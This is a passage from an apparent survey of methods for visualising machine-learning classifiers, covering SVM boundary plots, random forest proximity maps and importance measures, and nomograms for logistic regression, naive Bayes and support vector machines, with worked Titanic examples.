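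The R package *classifly* (Wickham, 2026), which Cook maintains, still uses this approach. It finds boundaries for many kinds of classifier by computing each point's "advantage", the probability of the most likely class minus that of the next most likely. Points with an advantage near 0 are likely to be near a boundary. With bagged trees, the shares of the vote could be used as probabilities, but only if there are many trees. In the three-tree example, the shares on either side of the staircase are two thirds and one third, so the advantage never falls below a third.

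### Slices

A flat boundary can always be rotated until it looks like a line, but a closed or strongly curved one may not look like a line from any angle. Suppose one class fills a ball of radius 1 in the middle of a cube with sides of length 4, and the other class fills the rest. A line of sight through the centre of the cube passes through 2 units of ball and 2 units of surroundings, so half of the points in the middle of the picture belong to the other class. That share rises towards the edge of the ball, so the viewer sees a blur even though the boundary is sharp.

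*A slice tour for finding hollowness in high-dimensional data* (2019) deals with this by showing only the points close to a plane through the data. In the example, a slice through the centre of the cube would show a clean disc. The paper applied the method to a support vector machine with three inputs and found a spherical boundary that projections had hidden. For another machine, with five inputs and a polynomial kernel, slices showed that the boundary curved near the centre, although projections had suggested it was almost flat. *New and simplified manual controls for projection and slice tours* (2022) let users steer the slices by hand and also applied them to classification boundaries.

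A slice contains few points when there are many inputs. Suppose every input runs from −1 to 1, and a slice shows two of them and keeps only the points where all the others are within 0.1 of zero. It keeps one point in a thousand with five inputs, and one in 100 million with ten. A program can generate artificial points inside the slice to draw the model's boundary, but there may be no real cases there to show whether that part of the boundary matters. A slice also doesn't show the space on either side of it.

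### Self-organising maps

Instead of making a user search for a good angle, Hamel, in *Visualization of Support Vector Machines with Unsupervised Learning* (2006), put all the cases on one fixed map. A self-organising map is a grid of units, each with a list of numbers as long as the description of a case. For each training case, the algorithm finds the unit whose list is most similar, then moves that list and those of its neighbours on the grid towards the case:

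new list = old list + h × (case − old list)

For example, if h = 0.1 and the case has the value 5, an entry of 2 moves to 2.3. After many rounds, neighbouring units have similar lists. Each case then goes on the unit it matches best, so similar cases end up close together.

Hamel marked the support vectors with asterisks and drew the boundary between the classes by hand. On a test problem with eight points in three dimensions, the support vectors lay along the boundary, as they should. The real boundary was a plane, but it appeared as a curve on the map because the map bends the space to fit it on the page. A reader can't tell from such a map whether the machine's boundary is flat or curved.

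In a map of 569 breast cell samples with 30 inputs each, the benign and malignant cases lay on opposite sides of a smooth boundary, with most of the support vectors along it. Hamel inferred that a few inputs would be enough to separate the classes. A ranking of the inputs by their weights in the linear machine suggested that four might be enough, and the map changed little when he left out the others.

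The map was less convincing for leukaemia, where there were 38 bone marrow samples and 7,129 genetic measurements. Some support vectors landed far from the boundary. Hamel kept the five measurements with the largest weights and retrained the machine. The new map had fewer support vectors, most of them close to the boundary. But he had chosen those five measurements for how well they separated the same 38 samples, so he should have expected a tidier map. Even random groups of samples would probably have separated, as they did in Bullinaria's test. Placing samples from the available separate test set on the map would have been a better check.

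The fourth data set had 52 cervical cell samples with 251 infrared measurements each. Hamel used a polynomial kernel of degree seven to pick out the precancerous samples. The boundary was in two pieces, and in one area of the map every case was a support vector. Khatami and Schultz regard a very high share of support vectors as a sign that a machine has memorised its data, which makes the result in this area suspect. Hamel wrote that the machine had not generalised there, and hoped that biology might explain why.

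The map's most important limitation is that it positions cases using the data alone. If the analyst changes the kernel or trains a different classifier, every case stays where it is, and only the asterisks and the line between the classes can change. A map that splits into two clean halves is therefore weak evidence about how the machine separates the classes. Since Hamel drew the line by hand from the positions of the support vectors, it may also miss parts of the machine's boundary where there are no cases.

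Dhar and Cherkassky describe a version by Wang and colleagues that fixes this last problem. The support vector machine classifies each unit's list of numbers as if it were a case, so the colours on the map come from the model. But they object that the user has to choose several settings for the map, and that it doesn't show the margin, the strip on either side of the boundary that the machine tries to keep clear.

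### Histograms of distances

*Visual SVM* (Poulet, 2005) reduces the picture to one dimension, the distance from each case to the boundary. It draws a histogram of these distances for each class, with correctly classified cases on the positive side and misclassified ones on the negative side. Tall bars far from zero on the positive side mean the SVM separates the class well. A cluster of errors just below zero means a different kernel might help. The method works for any number of inputs, and Poulet noted that it also works for other kinds of boundary, such as a split in a decision tree.

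The histogram does not show the shape of the boundary or which inputs matter. If the boundary is x + y = 1, the points (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1) are the same distance from it and fall in the same bar, even though their inputs differ. Poulet therefore linked the histogram to scatterplots of every pair of inputs. When the user selects the bars nearest the boundary, the scatterplots highlight the cases in those bars. On a public data set of image segments, the linked plots showed that class 7 was far from all the others and that one input, the average hue, was enough to identify it.

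Class 7 was an easy case. Poulet warned that a flat boundary involving many inputs may not be visible in any scatterplot of two of them. If the class depends on the sum of ten equally important and unrelated inputs, any two account for only a fifth of the variation in that sum, and the classes overlap in all 45 plots. The lack of a clear line is therefore not a reason to choose a curved kernel. Scatterplots also become impractical beyond a few dozen inputs, which is why Khatami and Schultz dropped them from the first version of their tool.

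For larger data sets, Poulet first used an automatic method to discard most of the inputs. On leukaemia data, it kept five of 7,129 inputs and the accuracy stayed at 94.12%. Among four other medical data sets, accuracy rose in two, stayed the same in one and fell from 98.66% to 96.64% in the fourth. The analyst can then draw the smaller model, but where the accuracy changed, the picture shows a different classifier from the original.

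Poulet's program measured the distances during training, which can make a boundary look better than it is. Dhar and Cherkassky drew a similar histogram for the support vector machine that distinguished handwritten 5s from 8s. It shows the value of f(x), with the boundary at 0 and the edges of the margin at −1 and 1. The 1,000 training cases formed two separate groups, with many cases exactly at the edges of the margin. The test cases partly filled the gap between the groups, and 1.23% of them were on the wrong side of the boundary.

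Training causes the piling up because it penalises cases inside the margin and, with enough inputs, can push nearly all of them out. It does not do this to new cases. An empty strip around zero in a histogram of training data is therefore weak evidence that the classes are far apart, and an analyst should draw the same histogram for cases not used in training.

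## Summarising the many trees of a forest

An analyst can summarise a forest by measuring, for example, how often its trees put two cases in the same leaf or how much their accuracy depends on one input. These summaries are useful with thirty inputs, when the analyst cannot draw the region that the trees vote for.

### Proximity maps

Breiman defined the proximity of two cases as the share of trees in which they land in the same leaf. The learning algorithm chooses forks that help to separate the classes, so two cases that often share a leaf are alike in ways that matter for the prediction, even if they differ in other ways. Suppose four trees sort the cases P, Q and R into these leaves:

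| Tree | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Leaf a | Leaf a | Leaf b |
| 2 | Leaf a | Leaf a | Leaf c |
| 3 | Leaf b | Leaf b | Leaf a |
| 4 | Leaf a | Leaf b | Leaf b |

P and Q share a leaf in three of the four trees, so their proximity is 0.75. Q and R share one only in tree 4, which gives 0.25, and P and R never share one, which gives 0. To draw a map, the analyst converts the proximities to distances and applies multidimensional scaling, which Bullinaria had used on the hidden activations of his reading network. Liaw and Wiener (2002), in *Classification and Regression by randomForest*, subtracted each proximity from 1. This gives distances of 0.25, 0.75 and 1, and since the first two add up to the third, the cases lie on a straight line with Q between the others. Rhodes, Cutler and Moon (2022), in *Geometry- and Accuracy-Preserving Random Forest Proximities*, took the square roots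 of these distances, which gives 0.5, 0.87 and 1, the sides of a right-angled triangle. The shape of a proximity map therefore depends partly on the convention for calculating distance, although Q is closer to P than to R on both maps.

According to the slides *Random Forests*, such a map shows which classes are close together, whether a class has clusters within it, and which cases are easy, hard or unusual.

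Liaw and Wiener mapped 200 crabs, using a forest trained without the crabs' species or sex. Such a forest learns to tell the real cases (class 1) from artificial ones (class 2). One way to make the artificial cases is to draw each measurement separately from the real values, which destroys the relations between measurements. On the map, the blue and orange forms were fairly well separated. The forest had no information about colour, so the separation must have come from the body measurements.

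### Exaggerated gaps

A map from a forest trained to predict the classes themselves is easier to misread. Such trees usually grow until every leaf contains training cases of only one class, so two cases of different classes that are both in a tree's sample end up in different leaves, however similar they are. Each case is in the sample of about 63% of the trees, so both are in it for about 40%. Two nearly identical cases from different classes therefore can't have a proximity much above 0.6, whereas two from the same class can reach 1.

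Rhodes and colleagues showed the effect on the data Gorman and Sejnowski used for their network, 208 sonar echoes with 60 inputs each. The forest misclassified about 16% of the echoes, but on the map the two classes looked almost separable by a straight line. One can measure the exaggeration by predicting each case's class from a vote of all the other cases, weighted by proximity. If the proximities reflect what the forest has learned, this vote should be wrong about as often as the forest. In one run, the forest's error was 16.9%, but the vote's error on the training cases was only about 2.4%.

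The forest's own error comes from out-of-bag cases, the ones that a given tree's sample left out. An earlier repair counted only trees in which both cases were out-of-bag. That leaves about 14% of the trees, or 68 out of 500, and on the sonar map it put some correctly classified echoes deep inside the wrong class. Rhodes and colleagues proposed using every tree for which case i is out-of-bag. In each of these trees, the sampled cases in i's leaf share a weight of 1 equally:

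p(i, j) = average over those trees of (1/number of sampled cases in i's leaf if j is one of them, otherwise 0)

They proved that the weighted vote then reproduces the forest's out-of-bag predictions. On 19 public data sets the two matched almost exactly, with small differences caused by how ties were broken. On the repaired sonar map, the misclassified echoes mostly lie between the groups or inside the wrong one. *Forest Proximities for Time Series* (2024) adapted this version to forests that classify time series. Anyone with an older map can check it by running the same weighted vote. If the vote's error is far below the forest's, the gap between the groups on the map is too wide.

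### Shuffling one input

A proximity map doesn't show which inputs bring two cases together. Permutation importance, which Breiman introduced with random forests, measures how much the trees rely on each input. For every tree, the program counts the out-of-bag cases that the tree classifies correctly, then shuffles the values of one input among those cases and counts again. If a tree gets eight out of ten cases right before the shuffle and five after, the input's importance in that tree is (8 − 5)/10 = 0.3. The input's overall importance is the average over all trees, and a chart ranks the inputs by this average.

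The same calculation works for a single case. In an example from *Random Forests*, the trees misclassify a case 10% of the time. Shuffling one input raises this to 11%, and shuffling another raises it to 35%. The effect of shuffling an input can differ between cases because a tree may test one input only on the left side of a fork and another only on the right.

Liaw and Wiener tried the importance ranking on forensic glass fragments described by nine inputs. A forest of 500 trees had an error of 19.2%, and the error stayed below 20% when they retrained it without sodium, potassium and iron. In a simulation with 1,000 inputs, the only two that carried information stood out clearly on the chart. They advised growing many trees because the importance values vary from run to run, though they found the ranking quite stable.

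### Correlated inputs

A stable ranking can still be misleading when inputs are correlated. Suppose a dataset contains the same measurement twice. Some forks will use one copy and some the other, so shuffling either copy leaves the same information available in the other, and both look less important than the measurement is. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* (2013) analysed this effect and noted that an input's importance also depends on how many other inputs it is correlated with.

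Correlation can inflate importance too. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, generated 2,000 cases with ten inputs and an outcome equal to their weighted sum plus a little noise. The first five inputs all had a weight of 1, so they should have tied in importance, and they did when all the inputs were independent. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked them above the other three, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. A linear model still ranked the inputs correctly.

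Hooker and Mentch blame extrapolation. If two inputs rise and fall together, shuffling one produces cases where one is high and the other is low, which are almost absent from the training data. In their example, a model uses both sex and pregnancy status as inputs, and shuffling pregnancy status produces pregnant men. A tree has to classify such cases with a leaf it built for quite different ones, so its prediction can change a lot even if the shuffled input has no effect on the outcome.

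The two complaints partly rest on different ideas of importance. Calling an input's importance masked compares it with how well the input could predict on its own, while calling it inflated compares it with the input's weight in the formula that produced the data. The duplicated measurement shows how much the result depends on the definition. Hooker and Mentch proved that permutation importance in a linear model is proportional to the square of the input's weight, so splitting a weight of 1 evenly between two copies gives each a quarter of the original importance. One alternative they recommend, removing the input and retraining the model, would give each copy an importance of about zero because the other replaces it. *Correcting Variable Importance Scored by Random Forests* (2026) proposes removing the correlated inputs before calculating an input's importance, which would give each copy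 roughly the full amount. All three answers are defensible, but readers can't tell which one a chart shows if it is labelled only "importance".

A chart with a separate column for each tree can show this kind of substitution, which a single bar per input, averaged over the trees, would hide. Urbanek, in *Handbook of Data Visualization*, grew trees on resampled breast cancer data and drew a rectangle for every combination of tree and input. The rectangle's size showed how much the tree's forks on that input improved the separation of the classes. In most of the trees, uniformity of cell size contributed most. Some of these also used uniformity of cell shape, while in others bare nuclei seemed to have replaced it.

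### Distances between trees

In 1998, Hugh Chipman, Edward George and Robert McCulloch proposed measuring how different two trees are, so that an analyst could group similar trees and study one from each group. Goode (2022) gives two of their measures in *Tracing Trees*. The fit distance between two classification trees is the proportion of cases for which they predict different classes. The partition distance is the proportion of pairs of cases that fall in the same leaf of one tree but in different leaves of the other.

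The partition distance can be calculated from the leaves of P, Q and R. Trees 1 and 2 both put P and Q together and R apart, so the distance between them is 0. Tree 4 instead puts Q and R together. It disagrees with tree 1 about two of the three pairs, so their distance is 2/3. Partition distance compares the rows of the same table that proximity compares by column.

If all the leaves involved predict the same class, the fit distance between trees 1 and 4 is 0. Trees in the same fit-distance cluster can therefore reach similar predictions in different ways. For example, if two inputs are highly correlated, one tree can test the first and another the second, and their predictions will match on nearly every real case. They may differ on a new case that doesn't follow the correlation. A third measure, which Banerjee and colleagues proposed in 2012, would separate these two trees because it compares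 which inputs trees use, but it ignores the thresholds.

Multidimensional scaling turns any of these distances into a map with one point per tree. The tree with the smallest average distance to the others in its cluster can represent that cluster. As with maps of hidden activations, the analyst should check how well distances on the map match the original distances.

### Trace plots

Urbanek's trace plot shows the trees themselves. It is a grid with a column for each input and a row for each level of depth. The first fork of a tree is a tick in the top row, in the column of the input it tests, and the tick's position within the cell shows the threshold. Lines connect it to the forks in the next row. The plot preserves every fork, and because the columns are fixed, two trees with the same forks look the same. In an ordinary diagram, swapping left and right branches can make them look quite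 different.

Drawing many trees on one grid with semi-transparent lines makes common paths dark and rare ones faint. Urbanek did this for trees that sorted Italian olive oils into regions. The first fork always tested palmitoleic acid, but the tests in the second row varied. Some patterns recurred further down, which suggests that the trees reached the same groups of oils by different routes. Urbanek had also drawn one of these trees on its own as an illustration, but it was a rare kind that did not follow the dark paths, so anyone who read only that tree would have got an untypical account of the data.

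The plot becomes crowded with larger forests. Goode drew one for a forest of 300 trees, up to 39 levels deep, which used nine inputs to predict whether the same gun had fired two bullets. The plot showed little except that some inputs were more common at the first fork and that the trees used all nine between levels 3 and 30. Goode's software can restrict the plot to the top levels or highlight the representative trees. Goode acknowledges that this loses information and may still leave too much detail for a pattern to be visible.

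Even the top row needs careful interpretation in a random forest, because the algorithm considers only a few randomly chosen inputs at each fork. With nine inputs and the usual three considered at a time, the best input is available at the first fork in only a third of the trees. Trees therefore differ at that level partly because of the random selection.

### Linked plots

da Silva, Cook and Lee (2017), in *Interactive Graphics for Visually Diagnosing Forest Classifiers in R*, combined several of these summaries in a web application. They built it for projection pursuit forests, whose trees split on weighted sums of inputs. One screen shows the raw data, a proximity map and the share of out-of-bag votes each case received for each class. Selecting cases in one plot highlights them in the others. This makes up for some of the proximity map's exaggeration, because a reader can select cases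 that look safely inside a group and check whether the trees really agree about them.

A second screen has a dot for each tree's importance values, and clicking a dot displays that tree and its error. The spread of the dots shows whether an input matters in most trees or only in a few. A third screen compares the forest with an ordinary random forest.

They illustrated the plots with the 200 crabs, now divided into four classes by species and sex. The two species were distinct, but the trees often misclassified a few blue males as blue females. They demonstrated the application on 159 fish of seven types, with six measurements each. They didn't test it with users, but it helped them find faults in their own tree algorithm, which tended to place boundaries too close to some groups.

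### Clusters of rules

Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues (2025), in *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation*, returned to distances between trees and included the thresholds. Each path from the top of a tree to a leaf is a rule that allows a range of values for every input. For one input, the distance between two rules is

1 − (length of the overlap)/(length of the longer range)

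For the ranges 0 to 4 and 2 to 6, the overlap is 2 and the longer range is 4, so the distance is 0.5. The program averages this distance over all inputs. It then matches each rule in one tree with the closest rule in the other that predicts the same class, and averages again. Two trees with the same rules in a different order have a distance of 0.

Averaging over all inputs can make two rules appear similar even when no case could satisfy both. If two rules have no overlap on one input and the same ranges on the other eight, their distance is only 1/9. Such rules appear more alike as the number of inputs grows.

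For each cluster of trees, a Feature Plot shows how often the trees use each input at each depth. A Rule Plot shows the rules of the cluster's most central tree, with shading for the ranges of similar rules in the other trees. Sondag and colleagues chose their distance measure partly because older measures gave weak clusters or were sensitive to outliers on their test data. Training a second forest from a different random seed would show whether the same clusters reappear.

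They tested the system on the forensic glass data, where the forest was 84% accurate, and watched two experts use it after the experts had practised on a simpler penguin dataset. Both experts could find the important inputs and the class most often misclassified. They were less sure why the errors occurred, and both relied heavily on the ordinary tree diagrams to confirm their findings.

In two clusters of trees from a forest that classifies glass, the first fork always tested barium. In another cluster, the trees tested barium only much later, often used magnesium and sodium as well, and had more complicated rules. Sondag and colleagues present these as different ways in which the forest classifies glass. But by default, the software chooses the test at each fork from only three of the nine inputs, picked at random, so barium may not have been available at the first fork of the trees that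 tested it later.

They also noticed that one cluster used all nine inputs to tell two kinds of building glass apart, and suggested that removing any input could make this harder. Liaw and Wiener had removed three of the nine with almost no change in the overall error, but that error covers all six kinds of glass, so it could hide a loss of accuracy for those two. Still, a forest with randomly chosen candidate inputs will end up using nearly all of them, even if some are unnecessary.

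## Drawing a nomogram for a model that adds up its inputs

An additive model, unlike a forest, fits on one page as a nomogram with a scale for each input's effect function. The reader finds a patient's value on each scale, reads off the points, adds them up and uses a final scale to convert the total into a probability.

### From railway earthworks to cancer charts

Nomograms come from civil engineering. In the 1840s, French railway engineers had to work out how much earth to dig from high ground and tip into low ground. *Mathematics of nomography* (Tournès, 2014) describes the graphical tables that Léon Lalanne devised to speed this up and that the government sent to all the engineers concerned in 1843. The reader of such a table looked for the point where three lines crossed. In 1884 Maurice d'Ocagne replaced the lines with points on scales, so that a ruler laid across two known values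 crosses a third scale at the answer. To add two numbers this way, one draws two upright scales and a third halfway between them with divisions half the size. A ruler from 2 on the left scale to 4 on the right crosses the middle scale at a height of 3, which is labelled 6.

Možina and colleagues date the invention of the nomogram to 1891, the year d'Ocagne published *Nomographie*, his first book on the subject. In the preface, he complained that calculation is usually long and always tedious. He estimated that drawing a chart often took a twentieth of the time needed to compute the equivalent table of numbers.

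The method reached medicine along with logistic regression. Lubsen, Pool and van der Does (1978), in *A Practical Device for the Application of a Diagnostic or Prognostic Function*, described a slide rule for diagnosing heart attacks. Možina and colleagues credit it as the first nomogram for such a model, but the paper offered it as an alternative to tables and nomograms, so somebody had evidently already proposed nomograms for these models. The statistician Frank Harrell later wrote a function that draws nomograms in the statistics languages S-Plus and R. In 1998, Michael Kattan and colleagues published a chart that predicts whether prostate cancer will return after surgery, and by 2004 oncologists were using several such charts in daily practice. Kattan also worked with Demšar, Zupan and colleagues on a version for naive Bayes, published in *Naive Bayesian-based nomogram for prediction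 of prostate cancer recurrence* (1999), and he was one of the four people behind the Titanic chart of 2004.

The reader has to do the addition in Harrell's charts, so R Documentation's *Draw a Nomogram Representing a Regression Fit* uses the term "partial nomogram". With d'Ocagne's charts, the reader could find the sum using a ruler.

### Scales for a logistic regression

Suppose a logistic regression adds 0.05 to the log odds of a heart attack for every year of age and 1 for smoking, and the patients are between 30 and 80. Age can then move the log odds by 50 × 0.05 = 2.5, and smoking can move them by 1. Harrell's function gives the longest scale 100 points by default, so each year above 30 adds 2 points and smoking adds 40. A smoker aged 60 has 30 × 2 + 40 = 100 points.

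In a table of coefficients, smoking would look twenty times as important as age. The blog post *Nomograms* argues against comparing coefficients, because the model adds up each coefficient multiplied by its input's value. Drawing that product also avoids the problem weight diagrams have with units, since an age scale has the same length in years or in months. The length still depends on the range of ages, so one patient aged 100 would lengthen the scale by two fifths without any change in the model.

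The scales need not be even. If the risk falls with age and then rises, Harrell's function makes the scale double back on itself.

### Scores for the Titanic

Because naive Bayes treats the inputs as independent within each class, the odds of class c against all other cases (c̄) are a product:

P(c|X)/P(c̄|X) = P(c)/P(c̄) × P(a₁|c)/P(a₁|c̄) × P(a₂|c)/P(a₂|c̄) × …

where X is the case and a₁, a₂ and so on are the values of its inputs. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, which is what a nomogram needs:

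log odds = log(P(c)/P(c̄)) + Σ log(P(aᵢ|c)/P(aᵢ|c̄))

The first term, −0.74 for the Titanic data, is the same for everybody. Each of the other terms is the score for one input's value. According to the lecture notes *L02 naive Bayes*, these scores are the "weights of evidence" that Good described in 1965.

Of the 711 people who survived the Titanic, 203 (28.6%) travelled first class, as did 122 (8.2%) of the 1,490 who died. The ratio of these percentages is 3.49, and its natural logarithm is 1.25. Možina and colleagues get the same ratio in fewer steps by dividing the odds of survival in first class, 203/122 = 1.66, by the odds for the whole ship, 711/1,490 = 0.48. Nothing has to be trained, so anyone with the counts can make the chart with a calculator.

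| Value | Survived | Died | Score (log odds) | Points from the average | Points from the leftmost value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Female | 344 | 126 | 1.74 | 100 | 100 |
| Male | 367 | 1,364 | −0.57 | −33 | 0 |
| First class | 203 | 122 | 1.25 | 72 | 72 |
| Second class | 118 | 167 | 0.39 | 23 | 35 |
| Third class | 178 | 528 | −0.35 | −20 | 3 |
| Crew | 212 | 673 | −0.42 | −24 | 0 |
| Child | 57 | 52 | 0.83 | 48 | 38 |
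| Adult | 654 | 1,438 | −0.05 | −3 | 0 |

Možina and colleagues rescale the scores so that the largest, 1.74 for being female, is worth 100 points, because they thought most people would rather add whole numbers than decimals. A woman in first class has 100 + 72 = 172 points, which gives the same probability of about 0.90 as adding up the log odds. The printed chart converts points to probabilities by placing a scale for the total beside one for the probability.

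The probability scale is uneven. It takes 42 points to go from the average chance, 32%, to 50%, another 126 to reach 90%, and 138 more to reach 99%. So the 72 points for first class raise a man's chance by 27 percentage points, from 21% to 48%, but a woman's by only 17, from 73% to 90%. The gain in log odds is the same for both, so for the chart's purposes this difference is not an interaction.

### Where to put zero

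On the Titanic chart, 0 points represents an average person on board. Values to the right of the zero line favour survival, and values to the left reduce its chance. Harrell instead shifts each scale so that its leftmost value is at 0, and adjusts the constant to compensate. In the last column of the table, which shows the result, 100 points are worth 2.32 on the log odds scale, and a total of 0 represents an adult man in the crew, whose chance of survival is about 14%. Both charts give the same predictions, but the second has no negative points.

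Možina and colleagues prefer to put zero at the average because a left-aligned chart makes values with different effects look the same. Male, crew and adult all sit at 0 on such a chart, although being male lowers the odds a lot and being an adult barely lowers them.

The choice also affects how a reader can handle missing information. In naive Bayes, an unknown input drops out of the sum. The probabilities of its values add up to 1 among the survivors and also among the dead, so the input multiplies the odds by 1 and scores log 1 = 0. With zero at the average, a reader who doesn't know a passenger's sex can skip that scale and still get the model's exact prediction. For a first-class passenger of unknown sex and age, that is a 62% chance of survival. Skipping the same scales on the left-aligned chart would mean assuming an adult man, which gives 47%. Logistic regression has no such shortcut,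 wherever zero is, because each coefficient allows for the other inputs, so the reader has to fill in every input. Možina and colleagues' software also lets a user who is unsure which of two values applies drag the marker to a point between them.

Left alignment is useful for comparing models. Možina and colleagues aligned their naive Bayes chart this way and put it beside one for a logistic regression on the same data. The two looked very similar except for the position of the crew. Naive Bayes puts the crew slightly below third class, while a logistic regression on sex and class puts it about 0.8 above. The higher placement is right because 97% of the crew were men, and naive Bayes counts men's poor survival twice, once under sex and again under crew.

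They write that crew "interacts" with sex and age, but the pattern they describe, a crew who were all adults and nearly all male, is a correlation between inputs. An interaction is a different fault, and a chart can have both. They also drew the two charts for votes in the US House of Representatives, using the six most informative votes. Three of the scales roughly matched and three clearly did not.

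### Confidence intervals

Some of the scores come from few people. There were only 109 children on board, for example. Možina and colleagues therefore draw an interval around each value, using the variance

1/(Nₐpₐ(1 − pₐ)) − 1/(Np(1 − p))

where Nₐ is the number of people with the value, pₐ is the share of them who survived, and N and p are the same figures for the whole ship. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard deviations either way. That gives 1.25 ± 0.21 for first class and 0.83 ± 0.37 for children, but only −0.05 ± 0.02 for adults, who made up almost everyone on board.

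Adding the variances of the constant and the three scores reproduces the published probability interval for a woman in first class, 0.87 to 0.92. This calculation applies the interval to the logarithm of the odds ratio, and a program should do the same. The printed formula applies it to the odds ratio itself, which must be a mistake.

### Pies and bars in MineSet

Naive Bayes already had its own drawing, the Evidence Visualizer in MineSet, a data mining program from Silicon Graphics. *Method, system, and computer program product for visualizing an evidence classifier*, a patent by Becker, Kohavi and colleagues granted in 1999, describes two views. In one, every input has a row of three-dimensional pies, one for each value, and each pie has a slice for each class. The slices for "female" are based on the share of survivors who were female (48.4%) and the share of the dead who were female (8.5%).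 Scaling these two shares to fill the pie gives slices of 85% and 15%. The height of a pie shows how many cases have that value.

The other view has bars for one chosen class. If s is the size of that class's slice, the "evidence for" bar has height −log(1 − s) and the "evidence against" bar has height −log s. For "female", these heights are 1.905 and 0.161, and their difference, 1.744, is the score on the nomogram. This holds for any value when there are two classes, because log s − log(1 − s) is the log odds of the slice. The nomogram combines the two sets of bars, which MineSet shows one at a time, into a single position left or right of zero.

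The separate bars are easier to misread. No bar can be negative, so "male" has a bar of 0.45 as evidence for survival, although being male made survival less likely. A reader can see this only by comparing the bar with the others in the row or by switching to the evidence against survival.

Možina and colleagues base their case for the nomogram on theories of perception. Citing the visualisation authors Edward Tufte and Colin Ware, they write that people judge positions along a line more accurately than slices of pies or heights of solid objects. People also have trouble reading amounts from colour saturation, which MineSet used to show confidence. The WPI report made the same kind of argument against the boxes in Hinton diagrams. Možina and colleagues did not test their argument by giving both displays to users. Pies also make it hard to see large differences between high scores. Slices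 of 95% and 99% look almost the same, but the scores behind them are 2.94 and 4.60, so the nomogram would place the second more than 50% farther from zero.

Pies work better than nomograms when there are more than two classes. One pie can show three species of iris as three slices, but a nomogram shows one class against all the rest, so three species need three charts. MineSet's users could also click on pies to select values and see how the predicted shares of all the classes changed, and they could hide unimportant inputs with a slider. In *Two Dimensional Evidence Visualizer*, Hansen and Becker (2020) patented a flat successor to the three-dimensional display.

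### Women in third class

A woman in third class has 100 − 20 = 80 points on the Titanic chart, which corresponds to a 66% chance of survival. In the official figures from the British inquiry of 1912, reported in *The "Unusual Episode" Data Revisited* (Dawson, 1995), 90 of the 196 women and girls in third class survived, or 46%.

| | Women, chart | Women, records | Men, chart | Men, records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
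| First class | 90% | 97% (141 of 145) | 48% | 34% (62 of 180) |
| Second class | 80% | 88% (93 of 106) | 28% | 14% (25 of 179) |
| Third class | 66% | 46% (90 of 196) | 16% | 17% (88 of 510) |
| Crew | 64% | 87% (20 of 23) | 15% | 22% (192 of 862) |

The official figures aren't exact. Dawson also gives a competing passenger count, in which 101 of 208 third-class women survived. That is 49%, still far below the chart's figure.

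On the chart, going from second class to third lowers the score by 0.74 for every passenger. In the records, it lowers the log odds by 2.13 for women and raises them by 0.25 for men. A single scale for class can't show a drop for one sex and a rise for the other, so it shows a value in between. The chart reproduces the model's prediction of 66% exactly, so the error is in the model.

The double counting that misplaced the crew explains only part of the error. A logistic regression on sex and class, which corrects for the correlation between them, gives women in third class a 60% chance. The missing interaction causes the remaining 14 percentage points of error, which no additive model of sex and class can remove without getting other groups wrong.

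Simonoff (1997), in *The "Unusual Episode" and a Second Statistics Course*, tested this by fitting logistic regressions to the same table and measuring how far each was from the recorded survival rates, using a statistic that is 0 for a perfect match. The statistic was 113 for the additive model of class, sex and age, where chance alone would produce about 8. Adding an interaction between class and sex lowered it to 46, and adding another between class and age lowered it to 1.7, which is no more than chance would produce. The second interaction reflects the inquiry's record that all 30 children in first and second class survived, but only 27 of the 79 in third class. Since children were less than 5% of the people on board, Simonoff was content to leave age out and describe the data by class, sex and their interaction.

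Confidence intervals do not reveal this error. The published interval for a woman in first class ends at 0.92, but 97% of these women survived. The same calculation for a woman in third class gives an interval from 0.60 to 0.71, well above the true rate. The intervals account for the uncertainty of a small sample, so more data would narrow them without reducing the error. To find the error, one has to compare the chart's predictions with the records for pairs of values, as in the table above.

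Harrell's function can show an interaction if the analyst has put it into the model. It draws a separate scale for one of the interacting inputs at each value of the other. The help page *Draw a Nomogram* (2001) already lists an option called "interact". For the Titanic, this would mean one scale for class among women and another for class among men. With 100 points for the highest value and 0 for the lowest, the women's scale would have first class at 100, second class at 70, crew at 69 and third class at 31. The men's scale would have first class at 22, crew at 11, third class at 5 and second class at 0. A woman in third class would then get a predicted 46% chance of survival, and readers could see that the order of the classes differs between the two scales.

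Extra scales take up space on the chart and leave less data for estimating each one. If age also interacted with sex and class, the chart would need four scales for class, and the position of first class on the scale for boys would be based on five people. The analyst also has to know which interactions to include. The Titanic model has three pairs of inputs to check, while a model with thirty inputs has 435.

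## Drawing a nomogram for a support vector machine

A support vector machine with a curved boundary can pick up an interaction, such as the one between class and sex on the Titanic, without an analyst specifying it first. But its formula is written in terms of training cases rather than inputs, so it can't be drawn directly as a set of scales. Jakulin, Mozina and colleagues (2005), in *Nomograms for visualizing support vector machines*, derived such scales from the formula. A review, *Support vector machines/relevance vector machine for remote sensing classification* (2011), lists what they wanted a picture to show: which factors matter most, how large their effects are and how they interact. Tours and maps of the boundary don't show the size of these effects.

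### From support vectors to scales

Cho and colleagues restate the method. It begins by splitting the machine's score, f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x) + b, by input. This works if the kernel is a sum of parts that each compare two cases on a single input, because the score is then a sum as well:

f(x) = b + Σₖ wₖ, where wₖ = Σᵢ αᵢyᵢK(xᵢₖ, xₖ)

Here xₖ is the new case's value for input k, and xᵢₖ is support vector i's value for the same input. The linear kernel has this form because it multiplies the two cases' values for each input and adds up the products. Suppose a machine has one support vector from each class, both with weight 0.5. The positive one is at (2, 1) and the negative one is at (0.4, 2). For input 1, the sum is 0.5 × 2x₁ − 0.5 × 0.4x₁ = 0.8x₁. For input 2, it is 0.5 × 1x₂ − 0.5 × 2x₂ = −0.5x₂. Each input now has a single weight, and the support vectors no longer appear in the formula.

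The score is proportional to the distance from the boundary, which is not yet a probability. A logistic regression with the score as its only input converts it, using a constant A and a slope B:

log odds = A + B × f(x)

Multiplying B through the sum then gives each input its own effect function:

log odds = β₀ + Σₖ βₖ, where β₀ = A + Bb and βₖ = Bwₖ

If b is −0.2, A is 0.1 and B is 2, a new case at (1, 0.5) gets these values:

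| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Constant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.80 | −0.25 | −0.20 | 0.35 |
| Log odds | 1.60 | −0.50 | −0.30 | 0.80 |

Log odds of 0.80 correspond to a probability of 0.69. Each βₖ becomes a scale, and the reader adds up the values as on any other nomogram.

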